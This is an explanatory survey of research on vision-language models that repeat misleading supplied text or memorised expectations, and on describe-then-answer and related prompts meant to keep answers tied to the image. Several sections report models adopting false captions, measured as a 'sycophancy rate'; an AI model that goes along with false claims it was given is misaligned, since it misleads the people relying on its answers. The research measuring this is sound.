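# Prompts that make vision-language models describe the image before answering, and how well they guard against misleading text and memorised expectations

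## What is a context-induced error, and how is it measured?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and interpret medical images. The image often comes with other text, such as a caption, an earlier report, a passage from a search engine or a remark by the user, and this text may be accurate, irrelevant or wrong. A context-induced error occurs when a VLM repeats wrong information from this text, even though it answers the same question correctly from the image alone.

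A related failure can occur without any misleading text. Given a picture of a puma that someone has altered to have five legs, a model may still answer "four" because it learned in training that pumas have four legs. This learned expectation is called a memorised prior, and the altered picture is called a counterfactual image. Researchers have tried several prompts to prevent both failures, and judging those prompts requires some understanding of where a VLM's answer comes from.

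### From image to tokens

Most current VLMs connect a vision encoder to a language model through a projector, as *LRCP* (2026) describes. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for one such model, Google's Gemma 3. Its encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces these to 256. The projector then converts them into vectors of the same size as those the language model uses for its text tokens, which are pieces of words. Each of the 256 resulting image tokens corresponds to a block of roughly 56 by 56 pixels, so a small detail may be represented by only one or two tokens.

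The language model receives the image tokens, the question and any supplied text as a single sequence. It then generates its answer one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes this as ordinary language modelling, except that some of the input tokens are visual and the model outputs only text. Nothing in this setup marks the image as more reliable than the supplied text. The language model's earlier training on text also influences its answers, and Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, suggest that the imbalance between text-only and image-text training data may explain why many VLMs favour text.

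### Three sources for one answer

An answer can therefore come from the image, from the supplied text or from the memorised prior. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, turned this into a formula and tested it. They gave four open models questions on which a passage and an image supported different answers, and degraded each source separately by blurring the image or replacing words in the passage. They also measured each model's preference between the two answers with only the passage, with only the image, and with neither. The formula is a weighted sum:

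s = a·t + b·v + p

Here s is the log-odds of the passage's answer against the image's answer when the model has both sources. The terms t and v are the shifts in those log-odds that the text alone and the image alone produce, and p is the model's prior, meaning its leaning with neither source. The weights a and b capture any general bias towards one kind of source.

In an invented example, the caption strongly supports its answer (t = 4), the image supports the other answer (v = −3), and the prior slightly favours the caption's answer (p = 0.5). The model gives images more weight (b = 1.2) than text (a = 1). The weighted sum is 0.9, which gives the caption's answer a probability of about 71%. So a model can follow a false caption even when it gives visual evidence more weight, because the caption supports its answer more clearly than the image supports the correct one. This is how Barua and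 colleagues explain much of what Deng and colleagues called "blind faith in text".

They fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source, then used them to predict cases with both degraded. The formula accounted for 80–86% of the variance in three models and 69% in Gemma 3. It predicts choices between two fixed answers well, but this doesn't show that the models compute such a sum internally.

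VLMs don't consistently favour the image, the supplied text or what they have memorised. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports that they often call a blue strawberry blue, despite having memorised that strawberries are red. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that models tend to prefer supplied information about things named in text, but memorised information about things shown in images. The source a model favours also depends on the kind of question. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, made either the image or the text harder to read. On arithmetic problems, five of six models moved away from degraded text more than from degraded images, while on charts all six did the reverse. A prompt that works on one kind of question could easily do little on another.

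### Notation and the families of prompt

Let V be the image, Q the question, C the supplied text, D a description of the image and A the final answer. The image-only baseline is A = VLM(V, Q). A joint prompt supplies everything at once, A = VLM(V, Q, C), and a context-induced error is a question that the model gets right under the baseline and wrong once it also has C. The prompts meant to prevent such errors fall into four families:

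- Describe-then-answer asks for D first and A second, in one call or two.
- Evidence separation asks the model to list what V shows, list what C claims, say whether they conflict, and then answer.
- A verification prompt has the model check a draft answer against V and revise it.
- Context-blind description withholds C while the model writes D = VLM(V, Q); a later call, the arbitration, compares D with C and gives A.

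The usual comparison is a visual-priority instruction, a sentence telling the model to prefer the image when image and text conflict.

### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions from the images alone and gets 60 right. With a misleading caption added to every question, 24 of those 60 answers become wrong, and 18 of the 24 match what the caption implied.

The switch-to-wrong rate is the share of questions the model answered correctly from the image but gets wrong once the caption is added (24 of 60, or 40%). The context-aligned error rate is the share of those 24 errors that match the caption's answer (18 of 24, or 75%). *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026), a benchmark of chest X-rays with accurate and misleading clinical context, defines both rates. The context-aligned error rate distinguishes a model that the caption steered towards a particular answer from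 one that the added text only disrupted. Its interpretation depends on the number of possible answers. With four options, a random switch to a wrong answer would match the caption a third of the time, so 75% indicates that the caption steered the model. With two options, every wrong answer matches the caption, so the rate is always 100% and can't show whether the caption steered the model.

*Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs* (Dang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier name for the first measure, the misleading rate from true to false. Its cues could be explicit, such as a statement that a wrong option was the true answer, or indirect, such as a remark that blue buses are rare in cities beside a picture of a blue bus. Across nine datasets, one deceptive cue turned 65% of the correct answers of twelve open models wrong. The paper's often-quoted average of 86% comes from a benchmark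 built from questions that had already misled at least six of those models, so it is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary questions.

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, a 998-case study of conflicting text, Lai and Huang (2026) used a different pair of measures. The text-following rate is the share of all answers that contain or agree with the central claim of a false text. The sycophancy rate is the share of all answers that do this and are also wrong about the image. "Sycophancy" usually means agreement with a user's stated opinion, but here the opinion comes from the supplied text. A second language model makes both judgements in separate calls, and an answer that declines to commit doesn't count as wrong.

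Computing these for the invented example also requires outcomes for the 40 questions that the model got wrong from the start. Suppose that, with the caption, the model answers 14 of them correctly, agrees with the caption on 12 (2 of them only in a hedged form), and is wrong in some other way on the remaining 14.

| Measure | Counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-to-wrong rate | 24 right answers that turned wrong | 60 right from the image alone | 40% |
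| Context-aligned error rate | 18 switched answers that match the caption | 24 switched answers | 75% |
| Text-following rate | 18 + 12 answers that agree with the caption | all 100 | 30% |
| Sycophancy rate | 18 + 10 that agree with it and are plainly wrong | all 100 | 28% |

Lai and Huang wrote their false texts to agree with the memorised prior, and their six models answered only 8.6–56.3% of the questions about unusual images correctly from the image alone. Many answers that count as text-following may therefore be answers the model would have given anyway. The text-following rate includes them because it counts any answer that agrees with the text. Only the switch-to-wrong rate measures change, because its denominator is limited to questions the model answered correctly without the text.

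### What plain accuracy hides

In the example, adding the caption lowers accuracy from 60% to 50%, with 36 answers staying right and 14 becoming right. A reader who saw only the two percentages would conclude that the caption turned 10 right answers wrong, when it turned 24 wrong. If 24 of the originally wrong answers had become right, accuracy would have stayed at 60%.

Something close to this happened in the chest X-ray benchmark when Lee and colleagues added an earlier X-ray of the same patient, which is ordinary and legitimate context. Average accuracy over ten models fell from 23.7% to 22.8%, but the average switch-to-wrong rate was 29.2%. In a milder case from Deng and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet's accuracy on everyday photographs rose slightly under misleading text, from 66.9% to 68.2%. Yet when its text-only and image-only answers differed and it gave one of the two, it gave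 the text-only answer about one time in ten.

The switch-to-wrong rate has its own weakness because it includes answers that were right by luck. The X-ray benchmark offers twelve labels, so random guessing would score about 8.3%, and two of the ten models scored 8.3% and 9.2% from the image alone. Their correct answers were probably mostly guesses, and almost any change to the input will flip a guess. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the count to initially correct answers can't remove these cases. The rate is most informative when the model is already good at the task.

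### Why a fair test includes accurate text

A prompt could reduce the switch-to-wrong rate to zero by making the model ignore all text. Suppose that accurate captions would raise the model in the example from 60 right answers to 85. If a prompt makes the model ignore every caption, it still gets 60 right with misleading captions, which looks like perfect robustness, but it also gets only 60 right with accurate ones. A test that used only misleading captions would not detect the loss of those 25 correct answers.

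Ignoring the text that comes with an image can make a model less accurate. On the same set of photographs, GPT-4o answered 78.4% of questions correctly from the image alone and 90.1% from accurate text with no image, although Deng and colleagues had that text generated from the known answers, so it was more helpful than most captions would be. They therefore tested every question with three kinds of text. Matching text supports the right answer, corrupted text supports a specific wrong one, and irrelevant text (random passages from Wikipedia) supports neither. The irrelevant passages help to separate errors caused by a false claim from errors that any extra text would have caused.

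Accurate context also supplies a baseline for the switch-to-wrong rate. Over five kinds of reliable context, the X-ray models abandoned 28.8% of their correct answers on average. Some of that may reflect the material, since most of the reliable notes and earlier images were authentic records that nobody had checked for exact agreement with the finding. Even so, a switch-to-wrong rate under misleading text needs a comparable figure under accurate text, or readers may attribute to the false content instability that any added context would have caused. The comparison should also include wrong answers that accurate text corrects, which Dang and colleagues defined as the misleading rate from false to true.

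### Sorting the kinds of context

"Accurate", "misleading" and "irrelevant" are still coarse labels. *ENTRAP-VL* (Goyal, Das and colleagues, 2026) classifies context by whether it is relevant to the item and how it relates to the truth. The second axis has three levels, because a statement can be false of one picture but possible elsewhere. One item shows a doormat that reads "welcome", and the question asks what the mat says.

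| | Related to the scene | Unrelated to the scene |
|---|---|---|
| True | The doormat is in front of the doorway; doormats remove dirt from shoes | The largest planet is Jupiter |
| False of this picture, possible elsewhere | The mat reads "departure" | None: such a claim has to be about the scene |
| False anywhere | Mats reduce weight when stepped on | Coins multiply in pockets |

Two more conditions cut the general facts down to a single word, such as "dirt" or "Jupiter", making eight kinds of text. Each of the dataset's 800 images has a question and three statements of each kind, which gives 19,200 possible insertions. A second set of 700 items uses a text question with an image as the context. When the answer is "elephant", for instance, the image may show an elephant, a rhinoceros or a truck. Goyal and colleagues offer the dataset as a measuring tool and report no results for any model.

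Most of the misleading captions, notes and reports in this field belong in the middle row. They are hard to detect because only the image, not the wording, can show that they are false. The two axes don't cover whether the text answers the question, which matters for measurement. "The mat reads departure" gives a wrong answer to its question. In another item, the question is what colour a bed is, and one of the contradictory statements is that the bed is made of glass, which doesn't imply any colour. Measuring a context-aligned error rate requires text that gives a wrong answer, like the statement about the mat. The true statements about a scene in *ENTRAP-VL* also don't compete with the correct answer and needn't supply it, so they can show whether harmless text disturbs a model, but not whether a prompt has stopped it from using helpful text. Testing that requires matching text of the kind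 Deng and colleagues used.

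## Does describing the image first keep the answer tied to the image?

The simplest test of describe-then-answer uses no supplied text, so only the image, the wording of the question and the model's memorised expectations can influence the answer. Here the prompt makes the model describe some of what the image shows before answering, but adds no new information.

### What each call receives

In the one-call form, the model responds to a single prompt by writing a description D and then an answer A in the same output. D is in the model's context when it writes A, so it draws A from P(A | V, Q, D) instead of P(A | V, Q), where V is the image and Q is the question. *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization* (2025) gives this rule for any reasoning written out in steps.

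In the two-call form, the first call returns only a description of the image. The second call receives that description and the question, and the developer decides whether to include the image as well.

| Form | Describing step receives | Answering step receives | A detail missing from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | V, Q | V, Q, D | The model can still take it from the image |
| Two calls, image kept | V, Q | V, Q, D | The model can still take it from the image |
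| Two calls, image withheld | V, Q | Q, D | Lost |

A description might help because the model can use the facts in it when generating later tokens. Once a model has written that the 2020 bar reaches 30 and the 2021 bar reaches 40, comparing the two years is a text problem, and language models have been trained on many of those.

It might also fail, because D comes from the same model with the same prior. If the prior is that pumas have four legs, the model may describe a five-legged puma as "standing on four legs". The answering step can then rely on that false description as well as the prior.

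### "Description then Decision"

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed the prompt as "Description then Decision" in *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task*. They tested it mainly on GPT-4V, then OpenAI's vision model, using the Winoground dataset. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "water is on and under a vessel" and "a vessel is on and under water". An item counts towards the text score only if the model picks the right caption for each image, towards the image score only if it picks the right image for each caption, and towards the group score only if it does both.

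The one-call prompt added an instruction to describe the relevant information in the image before answering. GPT-4V's text score rose from 69.25% to 75.25%, its image score from 46.25% to 68.75% and its group score from 39.25% to 58.75%. The group score's gain of 19.5 percentage points is the 50% relative improvement given in the paper's abstract. Human annotators scored 85.5%.

Two weaker models also improved on the text score, LLaVA from 25% to 33.5% and InstructBLIP from 17.5% to 31.5%. Random guessing would score 25%, so LLaVA began at chance and InstructBLIP below it. A model that always picks the first caption scores zero, because every item requires a different choice for each image. InstructBLIP's low starting score may therefore reflect a bias towards one position, and part of its gain could come from a reduction in that bias rather than from interpreting the images better.

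Wu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4V sometimes wrote a correct description and then a wrong answer, so they also tried splitting the description and the answer into two calls. In the first, they asked the model for the relevant image information and told it not to answer yet. In the second, they asked either GPT-4V or GPT-4 for the answer, giving GPT-4 only the description.

| Set-up | Image available when answering | Text score |
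|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, direct answer | Yes | 69.25% |
| GPT-4V, description and answer in one call | Yes | 75.25% |
| Two calls, GPT-4 answers directly | No | 72.25% |
| Two calls, GPT-4 analyses the options, then answers | No | 78.75% |
| Two calls, GPT-4V answers directly | Yes | 79.50% |
| Two calls, GPT-4V analyses the options, then answers | Yes | 80.00% |

Splitting the work into two calls raised the score by 4.25 points over the one-call prompt, or 17 of the 400 items. Without the image, the second model scored 7.25 points lower when it answered directly, but only 1.25 points lower, or five items, when it analysed the options first. Most of the descriptions must therefore have contained the information needed to answer the question.

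The task made it easier than usual to describe the relevant details, because GPT-4V was given both captions when it described the image, and the differences between them showed which details would decide the answer. An open question offers less guidance. Some descriptions still missed the deciding detail. In one item, the captions differed over whether a black dog or a lighter one was holding a toy. GPT-4V wrote that both dogs had their mouths on the toy, which fits either caption, and then chose the wrong one. With the best set-up, it got 23 of 27 items involving numbers right, but only 7 of 16 about the order of events.

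### Making the answer follow the description

A model can ignore a description in its prompt, so Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Description Grounding Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Reasoning in LVLMs*, combined describe-then-answer with a change to how the model picks its tokens. They had found that several VLMs could describe images fairly well yet failed on questions that required reasoning about them. The same models did better when GPT-4 rewrote those questions so that they could be answered from the text alone. This suggested that the models had the knowledge they needed but failed to connect it with the image.

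Their method, visual description grounded decoding, begins with an ordinary two-step prompt. The model describes the image, and the description goes in front of the question. As the model writes its answer, the method keeps only the most plausible candidates for each next token and scores them again against the prompt, including the description. The new score of a candidate w is:

score(w) = max over j of log p(w | x₍<j₎)

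Here x₍<j₎ is everything before position j in the prompt. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues write this as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Because one of the distributions puts all its probability on w, the divergence reduces to −log p(w). Converting the scores back into probabilities makes each candidate's probability proportional to its highest value of p anywhere in the prompt. A candidate is therefore favoured if the model gave it a high probability at some point in the description.

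Suppose a model is answering a question about a bus, and "red" and "blue" are almost equally likely as the next word. Earlier, in its description, the model wrote "the bus is blue", giving "blue" a probability of 0.90 and "red" 0.04 at that point. If neither word had a higher probability elsewhere in the prompt, the probability of "blue" in the answer becomes 0.90 / 0.94, or about 96%. The same calculation would favour "red" just as strongly if the description had wrongly called the bus red.

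Across eight models, the method scored higher than ordinary decoding on every benchmark in the main comparison. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues report relative gains of up to 33% in a score from 1 to 5 given by a GPT-4 judge. The largest was LLaVA-1.5's rise from 1.65 to 2.19 on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. Qwen2-VL, the strongest model on that set, rose from 2.97 to 3.59. The method uses a description and also changes how the model chooses tokens, so these results don't isolate the effect of the prompt.

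### What a description leaves out

Withholding the image from the answering call makes it easier to see what a description lacks. In *Clarification as Supervision*, Gkountouras and Titov (2025) paired a small VLM, the captioner, with a larger text-only model, the reasoner. They gave the captioner the image and a mathematical question, and prompted it to describe everything that could be relevant without answering, including objects, spatial relationships, colours and the exact wording of any visible text. The description was meant to let a reader mentally reconstruct the image. The reasoner answered from the description and the question alone.

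Before any retraining, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on seven benchmarks from 34.6% to 39.0%. Much of the gain probably came from the reasoner, which specialises in mathematics and has 32 billion parameters to the captioner's three billion. Accuracy rose from 21.9% to 32.8% on MathVision but fell from 64.5% to 59.7% on MathVista. The much stronger reasoner did worse on MathVista than the small model working directly from the image, most likely because the descriptions left out something the small model could use.

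Gkountouras and Titov then trained the captioner to supply what was missing. During training, the reasoner could request one further visual detail, which a frozen copy of the captioner provided from the image. A correct answer received a reward of 1 without a request and 0.7 after one, while a wrong answer received nothing. Only the captioner's first description was trained, so the highest reward went to descriptions that made requests unnecessary. In the final test, which allowed no requests, average accuracy rose from 39.0% to 43.4%. Training that rewarded only correct answers reached 40.3%. The 4.4-point gain came from retraining, so a user can't get it by changing the prompt.

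Separate runs let the reasoner request more detail at test time, which comes closer to measuring the value of a follow-up question. With the captioner trained only on correct answers, the reasoner made requests on 41% of MathVision problems and 50% of a sample of MathVerse problems. The reasoner was prompted to request information rather than guess, so some requests may have been unnecessary. Allowing them raised accuracy from 34.3% to 37.2% on MathVision and from 31.1% to 35.2% on MathVerse. More description doesn't always help, though. With the captioner trained on clarifications, allowing requests raised accuracy by about one point on MathVision but lowered it by 2.5 points on MathVerse.

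Gkountouras and Titov also report that denying the requests lowers accuracy on MathVision by 11.4 points, but their figures don't support this. The 11.4 points are the difference between accuracy on all problems (34.3%) and accuracy without clarification on the problems that prompted a request (22.9%). This difference shows that those problems were harder, not how much the missing details would have helped. If the requests affected only those problems, the overall gain of 2.9 points would correspond to a gain of about 7 points on them.

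After clarification training, accuracy improved most on angle problems in MathVision, by 10.4 points, and on solid geometry problems in the DynaMath benchmark, by 18.7 points. Both subjects depend on exact values and spatial relationships, which the original descriptions may have lacked. A description can easily omit these details and still sound complete.

Some images are hard to describe fully in writing, even when people check the text. In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) built a set of visual puzzles and sought complete written descriptions of some of them. They left out the puzzles about three-dimensional shapes and rotated figures, because text would have lost too much of the spatial structure or given away the transformation. Of the 395 natural-image puzzles in the other three categories, 209 passed their screening. Not all of the other 186 were impossible to describe,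 because the screening also removed puzzles whose full description would have revealed the rule.

### Wrong answers after correct descriptions

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also used those 209 puzzles to measure how often a good description leads to a good answer. They asked five models to describe each puzzle as if to someone who couldn't see it, then reason and answer, all in one response. A separate model compared each description with the verified one. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 92.8% of the 1,045 descriptions.

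The models ranged from the older LLaVA-1.6 to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026. Even the strongest models gave wrong answers to about 9–12% of the puzzles they had described correctly. When the researchers supplied the verified description along with the image, accuracy improved but errors remained. Better descriptions would therefore prevent some mistakes, but not those in the reasoning afterwards.

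The reverse also happens, because a right answer can follow a faulty description. Accuracy combines the two cases:

P(A right) = P(D right) · P(A right | D right) + P(D wrong) · P(A right | D wrong)

Suppose a model answers one question about each of 100 images. It describes 80 of the images correctly and answers 90% of the questions about them correctly, which gives 72 right answers. If it also answers half of the questions about the other 20 correctly, its total is 82. Ten of those 82 answers follow a wrong or incomplete description, but a reader can't tell that from the accuracy figure alone.

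Such answers are possible because the image remains available throughout a single call, so the model can use a detail it never mentioned. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues add that models with a separate reasoning phase may do some of their reasoning before they write the visible description. The model could then have settled on an answer before writing the description. Putting the description first therefore doesn't prove that the answer depends on it. Withholding the image from a second call forces the model to rely on the description for visual information, but any detail missing from the description is then lost.

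### Details that don't come from the image

A description can also contain things that the image doesn't show. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues devised a test for invented details that probably come from language habits. For each invented phrase in a VLM's description, they gave the preceding text, without the image, to the VLM's underlying language model. If that model's first choice for the next token matched the VLM's, they classed the phrase as a language hallucination, because the preceding words were enough to produce it. Such hallucinations are a particular risk for describe-then-answer, because each sentence of a description becomes part of the context for the next.

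Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues found that models invented more details when describing charts and mathematical figures than when describing everyday scenes. Descriptions are therefore less reliable for some of the images where the answer depends most on an exact reading.

Plausible but absent objects are another weak point. *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) reports a re-run of visual description grounded decoding on LLaVA-1.5 7B. The method improved reasoning, but did less well on questions about objects that are missing from the picture but often appear alongside the ones in it. For example, if the picture shows a plate without a fork, but the description mentions a fork because plates usually come with one, a method that favours words from the description will repeat the mistake.

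A benchmark from June 2026 provides some evidence on the related question of how much a model could answer with no image at all. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images and their original questions from existing datasets, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four harder questions for each image. Three of these drew on the original question, on simpler sub-questions about the image, or on both. For the fourth, called Vision-Grounded, Gemini received only the image, so that no earlier question could influence the wording.

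All eleven VLMs did worst on the Vision-Grounded questions, with accuracy of 10–42%, compared with 40–74% on the original questions. The new questions were also harder, so the drop alone doesn't show that the models had been relying on wording or prior knowledge. Singla and colleagues therefore gave six open-weight models the same questions without the images.

| Model | Original question, with image | Without image | Vision-Grounded question, with image | Without image |
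|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 8.7% | 42.0% | 3.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 3.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2% | 7.0% | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7% | 5.6% | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 39.8% | 5.4% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 3.0% |

Without the image, accuracy was between about 1% and 9% on all five kinds of question, so most of the correct answers must have required the image. This is good evidence that the benchmark tests vision, but it does little to explain the wrong answers that models give when they have the image. Those could come from the memorised prior, from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning.

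In another experiment, they added the sub-questions about an image, with the correct answers, to the prompt for the harder question Gemini had built from them. Average accuracy over the eleven models rose by about 18 points. Correct facts in the text clearly help a model that also has the image, although here the added text supplied much of the solution. In describe-then-answer, the model has to produce such facts itself and may get them wrong.

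The benchmark's construction shows how often that can happen on difficult questions. For every Vision-Grounded question it wrote, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, set out step-by-step reasoning based on the image before answering, as these prompts require. Human reviewers corrected 231 of the 540 answers, or 42.8%. Gemini was told to make the questions extremely difficult, so the rate for ordinary questions should be lower.

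The test without images scored only final answers, so a response was marked wrong whether it pointed out the missing image or described an imaginary chart and read a number off it. The difference matters for describe-then-answer prompts because a model that readily describes an image it never received may also invent details where a real image is unclear. A user can check for this by running the description prompt once with the image and once without it. Any detail that appears both times may have come from the question or the model's memorised expectations, and needs separate confirmation before it counts as evidence from the image.

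## Can a prompt make a model set aside what it remembers?

A model's description can reflect what it remembers about a subject as easily as what the image shows. To measure how strong this memorised prior is, researchers alter one detail of a familiar subject and ask a neutral question about it, with no supplied text.

### Five-legged pumas and four-striped shoes

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*. It contains 1,392 images, including three sizes of each picture. An image generator gave 91 animals an extra leg, so that birds had three and mammals five. Other pictures show an Adidas shoe with four stripes, an Audi logo with five circles, a national flag with one star or stripe too many or too few, a chessboard with a piece missing, or a Sudoku grid with an extra row. The set also has optical illusions, half of them altered so that the well-known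 answer is wrong, and grids the researchers invented in which one cell breaks the pattern.

The questions were neutral, for example "How many legs does this animal have?" Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini correctly answered every question about unaltered versions of the familiar subjects, but their average accuracy on the test images was 17.05%.

| Subject | Correct | Expected but wrong answer | Any other wrong answer |
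|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.12% | 94.14% | 3.74% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 92.99% | 0.88% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 88.92% | 1.83% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% | 5.83% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% | 4.29% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% | 0.08% |
| Invented grids | 22.44% | 43.45% | 34.11% |
| Mean | 17.05% | 75.70% | 7.25% |

If anything, the mean overstates the models' accuracy, because half of the illusion images are originals, for which the familiar answer is right. The models scored 78.02% on those and 23.74% on the altered ones. The mean of the other six subjects is 11.4%. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues added later, reached 30.72% overall and 84.72% on chess pieces, but only 4.76% on animals.

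No model can have memorised the grids, yet 43% of the answers matched the surrounding pattern instead of the odd cell. Some of what looks like memory in the other rows may therefore be a more general failure to detect one exception in a regular picture.

The gap was even larger when the test used yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right about 100% of the original images and 25.11% of the altered ones. But the right answer was always "yes" for an original and "no" for an altered image, so a model that said "yes" to everything would score 100% and 0%. VLMs do tend to say "yes", which is why *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) left such questions out of its own test. The same tendency may have affected another of Vo and colleagues' experiments, which showed the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether the two had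 the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" for only 11.76% of the pairs. The counting results are better evidence, because the models had to produce a number and usually produced exactly the memorised one.

Vo and colleagues then removed the background, for instance by cutting the subject out of a photograph. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the share of expected-but-wrong answers fell by almost twice as much, from 75.70% to 35.12%, because other wrong answers grew from about 7% to about 27%. Removing the surroundings that trigger the memorised answer therefore exposed many ordinary miscounts. A prompt that only stopped a model from giving the usual number would have the same problem.

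### What an instruction changes

The most direct prompt against this failure tells the model to ignore its expectations. Vo and colleagues began each prompt with a sentence telling the model not to assume anything from prior knowledge and to "answer only based on what is visible in the image". In a separate run, they let the model answer normally and then asked it to double-check.

| Model | Plain question | Told to use only the image | Told to double-check |
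|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02% | 19.72% | 20.22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.59% | 19.29% | 20.86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.88% | 14.38% | 16.00% |
| o3 | 18.50% | 18.94% | 21.02% |
| o4-mini | 20.25% | 22.25% | 20.61% |
| Mean | 17.05% | 18.92% | 19.75% |

The average gains are 1.87 and 2.70 points. Across five runs of the plain questions, the standard deviation was 0.68 points for o4-mini and 0.36 for Claude, so the gains of about half a point or less could easily be chance. The gains of around four points probably aren't, but even then the models got about four in five answers wrong.

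A third prompt, closer to describe-then-answer, asked the model to locate each leg, count the legs one by one and then give the total. Average accuracy on the animals rose from 2.12% to 2.80%, and Gemini stayed at zero. The prior can shape such a list just as it can shape a description, so a model can name a front left, a front right, a back left and a back right leg, count them correctly and arrive at four.

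The procedure can work in a model trained to use it. Vo and colleagues also tested Molmo, a family of open models that its developers trained to mark objects with coordinates. Molmo-72B scored 90.11% on the animal questions where it pointed to objects. The model chose when to point, so those questions may have been easier than average, but the score is still far above 2.80%. Wording also mattered for the two Molmo models. They pointed in 63% of cases when the prompt began "Count" and in 39% when it began "How many", and their accuracy over all subjects was 45.29% and 29.49% respectively. The same change of wording raised the accuracy of the five general-purpose models by 1.2 points. A few words can apparently improve accuracy a lot if they trigger a procedure that the model learned in training, but spelling out the procedure for a model without that training helps very little.

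A prompt's wording can also lower accuracy. When Vo and colleagues named the subject in the question, writing "the left Nike shoe" instead of "the left shoe", accuracy fell from 20.25% to 13.16% for o4-mini and from 16.59% to 14.18% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is a little worrying for prompts that ask for a description first, since most descriptions begin by naming the subject.

By contrast, *CounterCount* found almost no change when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in their questions. The two results are compatible if the name matters mainly when the picture doesn't already make the subject obvious. A VLM can recognise a parrot in a photograph without being told what it is. Most of the loss in Vo and colleagues' test came from chess pieces, where o4-mini's accuracy fell from 44.10% to 15.62%. Accuracy on animals was unaffected, but it was already so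 close to zero that it had no room to fall.

### A warning that the picture may be altered

Alzahrani and colleagues tested more recent models on a wider range of subjects. Their dataset pairs 554 altered images with the ordinary versions, covering 379 subjects such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Sixteen models answered four-option multiple-choice questions with their reasoning modes switched off. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people averaged 98.9% and 97.5%.

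The models gave the usual number in 39.1% of their answers about altered images and some other wrong number in 11.4%. The usual number therefore made up 77% of the errors, compared with a third expected by chance. Newer commercial models have the same problem. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, below two open models with around 30 billion parameters.

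The researchers then added a warning that some images had been digitally altered and might have unrealistic counts, followed by "Count only what you actually see." Unlike an image-only instruction, this gives the model a reason to expect something odd. Accuracy on the altered images rose by 4.3 points to 53.8%, and the share of memorised answers fell by 4.8 points. The warning removed about one in eight of the memorised answers, and correct answers replaced nearly all of those. It had little effect on the ordinary images, so including it does little harm. People scored about the same with and without it.

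The models were much more likely to give the usual number when the alteration removed something, such as one of a dog's legs (64–67% of the time), than when it added something (22–36%). Written descriptions would probably show the same asymmetry, since an extra tail is something visible to mention, unlike a missing leg. So when a description mentions no anomaly, a user has less reason to trust that nothing is missing than that nothing was added.

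### "Consider only the image" and "ignore the image"

All of these prompts direct the model towards the image. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether instructions can also direct it towards what it remembers. The benchmark has 3,049 altered images about colour, size, weight, count, and place or time. For each image, the model gets the same question twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. It succeeds only if it ranks the image's answer higher in the first case and the memorised answer higher in the second.

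A prompt can fail to make a model set aside either its memory or the image. A model told to consider only the image still says that a horse with an abnormal number of legs has four. A model told to ignore a picture of a watermelon with a red rind still says that the rind of a watermelon is red. Li and colleagues found that the models leaned towards memory on questions of count, weight, and place or time, and towards the image on questions of colour and size. This fits the earlier finding that VLMs readily call a blue strawberry blue.

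Six small open models ranked the image's answer higher in 45.7% of the examples on average when told to use the image, and the memorised answer higher in 68.9% when told to ignore it. They succeeded, meaning they followed both instructions, in 14.7%. Since there are only two candidate answers, subtracting 14.7% from each of the other figures shows that the models ranked the image's answer higher under both instructions in 31.0% of the examples, and the memorised answer higher under both in 54.2%.

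Li and colleagues also ran the test with a sentence stating the odd fact in place of the image, which allows a comparison:

| What the model preferred | Odd fact shown in an image | Odd fact stated in a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The answer the instruction called for, both times | 14.7% | 43.4% |
| The memorised answer, both times | 54.2% | 26.1% |
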